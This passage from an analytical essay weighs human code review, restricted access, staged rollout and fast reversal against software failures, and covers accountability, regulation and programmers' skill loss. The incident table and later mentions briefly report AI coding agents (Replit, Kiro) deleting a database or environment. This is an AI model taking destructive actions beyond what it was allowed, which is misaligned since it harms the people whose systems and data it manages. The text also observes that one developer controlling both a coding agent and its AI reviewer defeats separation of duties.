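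According to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which quotes Business Insider, Treadwell attributed some of the failures to basic safeguards that were missing or that engineers had bypassed, including a requirement that two people authorise a change. Where engineers bypassed the rule, a further rule would have helped only if software had enforced it. OpenClaw AI, a blog and a weak source, reports that the 5 March outage came from an undocumented change unrelated to AI and led to the loss of 6.3 million orders. If that is right, the reported sign-off rule would not have covered the larger of the two losses.

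Treadwell also described data corruption that took hours to repair, and changes that spread too widely because the systems lacked suitable safeguards. Amazon likewise concedes that its systems let a user error have more impact than it should have. Better limits on how far a change can spread are therefore the only remedy both accounts support.

### Which safeguard fits which failure

The table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have prevented the failure or greatly reduced the harm. "Review" here means a second person approves the specific step that did the damage. Amazon's retail outages share one row because few details of each have been published.

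| Failure | Review | Restricted access | Staged rollout | Fast reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes, by comparing the eight servers | Yes, through an automatic trading limit | No, the stages ended before the affected orders arrived | No, the revert made it worse; a quick shutdown would have helped |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Doubtful, the definition was wrong | No | Yes | Only for computers that had not yet crashed |
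| AWS, October 2025 | No, there were far too many plans | Yes, by barring deletion of the plan in use | Doubtful, one plan covered the whole region | Yes, if software had restored the last working addresses |
| Replit, 2025 | Probably | Yes | No | Yes, it recovered the data |
| Kiro, 2025 | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Possibly, but recovery took 13 hours |
| Amazon's shop, 2026 | Possibly, if nobody could bypass it | Unknown | Probably | Probably, for the damaged data |

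Restricting access works best, provided the limits apply to software as well as to people and agents. The drawback is that an agent without access to a live system cannot repair it if it fails at night. Someone therefore has to decide when to grant wider access, though this should rarely be necessary.

Staged rollout would have done little for Lemkin because he had only one database. Fast reversal worked for him because Replit had a stored copy of the data, but it could not have undone Knight's unwanted trades.

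Review would have helped most where the reviewer had a simple question to answer, such as whether all eight servers matched or whether anyone still needed the environment. Almost none of the damage came from the kind of new code that people review in a pull request. At Knight it came from an incomplete installation, at CrowdStrike from a pattern file, at AWS from a deleted plan, and in the Replit and Kiro cases from a command. A team could carefully review every line of its code and still suffer any of these failures if those other kinds of change bypass the gate.

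These cases therefore do little to settle whether people should read AI-written code. None of them provides good evidence that faulty AI-written code reached customers and that a careful reader would have stopped it. Such failures may still be common, since most companies never publish the cause of an ordinary outage.

### The failures that nobody records

A list of disasters is a biased sample for judging gates, because when a gate works, the harmful change is rejected and there is usually no incident to report.

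Suppose 200 changes in a year would each cause an outage, and reviewers stop 150 of them. The other 50 each lead to an outage report in which a reviewer had approved the change. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that review never works, although it prevented three quarters of the outages.

Hindsight bias can also favour gates. After a failure, it is easy to find a check that would have caught it and to forget how many other checks would have seemed equally sensible beforehand. Knight's double-check looks clearly worthwhile now that the loss is known. To judge the general value of such a check, one would also have to count the deployments that went well without it and the times a second technician looked and missed the problem.

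A company can correct for some of this by recording what its gates stop. Each month it could take a sample of the changes that reviewers rejected or sent back for a fault, run the original versions in a test environment, and count how many would have harmed customers. Amazon says it already reviews operational incidents whether or not they affected customers. Also reviewing the incidents that gates prevented would show which gates catch serious faults and which only make people wait.

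## Responsibility, law and understanding of the system

Some people defend human approval even where it catches few faults, because they think someone must be accountable when a system does harm. They argue that a person can fairly be held accountable only for what they understood and could have stopped. An approval gate is supposed to meet both conditions, because the approver has seen the change and could have refused it.

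### A reviewer with 50 changes a day

If a reviewer approves 50 AI-written changes a day and each has 61 lines, the median at the customer-support company in April 2026, the day's total is 3,050 lines. Reviewing them at the 150 lines an hour that Fagan planned for an inspection meeting would take about 20 hours. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than ten minutes per change, and one who had only two hours would have less than two and a half minutes.

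The reviewer had the authority to stop any of these changes, but that authority is of little use to someone who can't tell which ones to stop. Telling them apart takes time and knowledge of the code, which the gate doesn't provide. If the reviewer refused everything they had no time to read, the team's work would stop, and whoever set the workload would probably object.

People can sometimes be responsible for harm even if they didn't understand what caused it. Responsibility can mean taking the blame, paying for the damage, or explaining what went wrong and fixing it. Blame seems to require some knowledge and control, but a company can owe compensation for a fault that none of its managers knew about. Explaining and fixing a fault requires someone who can find the cause afterwards, whether or not they approved the change.

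People also accept responsibility for work they haven't examined, as a Qualified Person does for much of a batch record. In Three Dots Labs' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, a programmer whose AI tools had produced 50,000 lines for one feature argues that what matters is how much code a team can be accountable for. The programmer often doesn't read the code for a product's visible pages, as long as the pages look right and work. If those pages fail, the programmer is responsible for deciding that nobody needed to read the code.

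By the same reasoning, it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for missing a subtle fault in the 37th change of the day. It might be fair to blame them for signing 50 approvals without telling anyone that they couldn't read the code, and it would be fairer still to blame a manager who knew this and didn't change the workload.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on the person nearest the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

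One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks, and the control room did not show the operators what they needed to know. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

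A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The manufacturer took the blame for the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning. A code reviewer would be easier to blame than those technicians, because the reviewer's name is on the approval, the faulty lines were on the screen, and the fault will look obvious once someone has found it.

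Companies can relieve reviewers of much of this burden by carrying the liability themselves. They set the workload, pay for the tests and decide how fast a change spreads, so liability presses them to reduce risks they can control. They can also buy insurance. After Knight Capital's losses, the SEC issued its order against the company, not the technician who missed a server during the deployment.

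This is a good answer to who pays, but Elish is mainly concerned with whom people blame. A company that pays every claim can still dismiss the reviewer or describe the failure as "user error", as Amazon did after Kiro's deletion. Companies also don't always pay. Stanford Law School notes that the terms for AI-built products contain almost the same "as is" clauses as older software, which leave much of the loss with the customer. How far a company can avoid paying depends on the law.

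### What the rules require

Few of the rules people cite for human review require anyone to read each change. The table covers five sets of rules. In it, "ordinary software" means something like an online shop or an office program.

| Rules | Must a person approve each change? | Could an automated check suffice? | Do they cover ordinary software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls over financial reporting | The law doesn't say so, but many companies require it | Possibly, if the company can satisfy its auditor | Only if it affects a listed company's accounts |
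| PCI DSS, for card payments | An authorised party must approve changes to live systems | For the code review, yes; for the approval, guidance says no | Only if it is in or connected to systems that handle card data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | The article doesn't cover the checking of code | No, only high-risk AI systems |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Often, though some learning safety systems need an outside assessment | No, only software that is part of machinery or its safety functions |
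| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Yes, but no check removes liability for a defect | Yes, if a company supplies it commercially |

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to maintain internal controls over their financial reports and assess them every year. It doesn't mention pull requests, and companies choose their own controls. Separation of duties is a common choice because a programmer who can change the accounting software alone could hide a theft, whereas if changes require two people, both would have to take part in hiding it.

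An AI reviewer can weaken this protection even if it reads code well. A developer who instructs the coding agent and can also edit the reviewer's instructions controls both the code and its review. The protection remains if somebody else controls the reviewer and the developer can't bypass it. An auditor might accept that arrangement, though Meta still has people review code covered by these rules.

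The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) is an industry standard that binds companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. It requires a review of custom software before release, by a person, a program or both. If a company uses manual review, someone other than the author must examine the change and management must approve it. Anyone with formal accountability for releases counts as management, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the change, so manual review takes at least three people.

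A company that reviews code only by software avoids that clause, but it still needs documented approval from an authorised party before changing a live system. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is guidance rather than a requirement, advises that an AI system should not give management-level approval, because it cannot accept responsibility, and that the path from writing code to deploying it should not be fully automated. The guidance also allows a person to give blanket approval for some AI actions, such as installing security patches, if a risk analysis supports it.

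PCI DSS requires someone to approve the change but doesn't necessarily require anyone to read the code. A payment company could probably run a pipeline like StrongDM's if an authorised person approved each release. The standard also states that manual review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code, and it recommends monitoring reviewers' workloads.

Under the EU's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. A human on the loop can often meet this requirement. The article requires people to approve individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for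 policing, migration, border control and asylum.

If a bank used AI-written code in a credit-scoring system, Article 14 would therefore concern the staff who can overrule a score, and wouldn't require a programmer to read the code. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists the new deadline for these obligations as December 2027 (originally August 2026) for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI built into regulated products.

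Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this duty for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, when the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that awareness may not help much.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, relies mainly on built-in safeguards rather than human gates. Manufacturers must design machines so that operators seldom need to intervene. Emergency stops may supplement other safeguards but not replace them, and some guards must have interlocks that prevent a dangerous machine from starting until the guards are closed. The regulation relies on interlocks because a person may react too late or put a hand in the wrong place.

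The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Machinery is no longer directly covered by the AI Act's high-risk rules, though medical devices and toys still are, as the law firm Freshfields explains. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. It is therefore too early to know exactly what human overseers will have to do.

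The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers much more ordinary software. It applies, through national laws, to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. If a faulty update to a heating controller burned down a house, the maker would owe compensation regardless of how many people had reviewed the update.

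Stanford Law School asks who is liable when an error in code that nobody has read causes a failure. Under this directive, the manufacturer is liable for the harms covered, and its contract cannot exclude that liability to the injured person. The employee who approved the change is not liable under the directive. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A shop whose refunds were 2% too low would be liable for them under other laws or its contracts.

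### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

A company that accepts liability still needs someone who can repair the system. People who stop reading code or running a process may lose that ability, and Stanford Law School considers this loss a greater risk of software factories than bad code. The argument holds only if AI will sometimes be unable to make the repair itself, as happened at HumanLayer. Such failures should become less common as models improve, but a company where nobody understands the system is relying on one never happening during a serious outage.

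Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the main ideas.

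The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

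The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on reading code. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which probably taught them more about debugging. Those who used AI learned very different amounts:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
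| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about ideas and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked better questions may already have been more curious or capable. The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show how quickly an experienced engineer forgets a system, or how years of reviewing agents' work would affect an engineer's understanding. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because users have less need to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

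Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews one with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation when people later worked without AI. The gains were mostly among people who asked it to explain ideas. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help made people perform worse when they later worked without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

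Records of real practice show a similar result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among those who had reached elite contests that ban AI, perhaps because people who don't really learn fail to qualify.

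### Skill loss among operators

Evidence about operators is older and mostly less direct. Bainbridge warned that operators could lose their skills but didn't measure the loss. Three Mile Island is a poor example of skill loss because the instruments were misleading, and a well-practised crew could have failed too.

Elish's best example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two relatively junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. When the plane lost lift, one of them raised the nose, although the standard remedy is to lower it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

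Lack of manual practice is a plausible cause, and Elish cites research finding that skills fade when automation takes over. But the crew also faced confusing alarms. At the most extreme angles the stall warning stopped, and it returned when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. One accident can't show how much each cause contributed, let alone how fast chemical plant operators lose their skills.

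### Keeping the knowledge without approving everything

Approving changes is a doubtful way to maintain repair skills. A reviewer reads somebody else's solution and rarely has to find out why a system has stopped working. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had struggled with errors themselves gained most in debugging. Silent approvals probably teach even less. Review keeps people informed about what has changed, which an occasional exercise can't do, but a weekly walkthrough of the important changes could do the same without delaying every release.

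Drills let engineers practise the repair itself. For example, a team could plant a fault in a copy of its product and have engineers find it without AI. A four-hour drill every month would take less than a third of the time that Google's developers spent on review in the 2010s. Drills can also cover emergencies that almost never occur in routine work, such as the one on Flight 447, but only if the organisers think of them first.

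Comprehension audits show whether people understand a system, and expecting one gives a team a reason to study it. But answering audit questions gives people little practice at repairs. Audits therefore work well with drills, because each drill can use a part of the system that nobody could explain in the last audit.

Periodic manual work maintains ordinary skills. Engineers could fix a few real bugs each month without AI. At Yokkaichi, an operator who took over the two valves for one eight-hour shift would make about 32 adjustments at the old rate. Manual control might waste some steam. A more dangerous plant should use a simulator instead.

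PCI DSS already requires training for developers of custom software at least once a year, and advises companies that rely only on manual code review to train their reviewers regularly. Nobody has compared drills, audits and manual work with routine approval over a year or more, so the case for using them to maintain skill rests on short learning experiments and the plausible idea that people get better at what they practise.

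Companies would also have to supervise any exercise meant to be done without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did.
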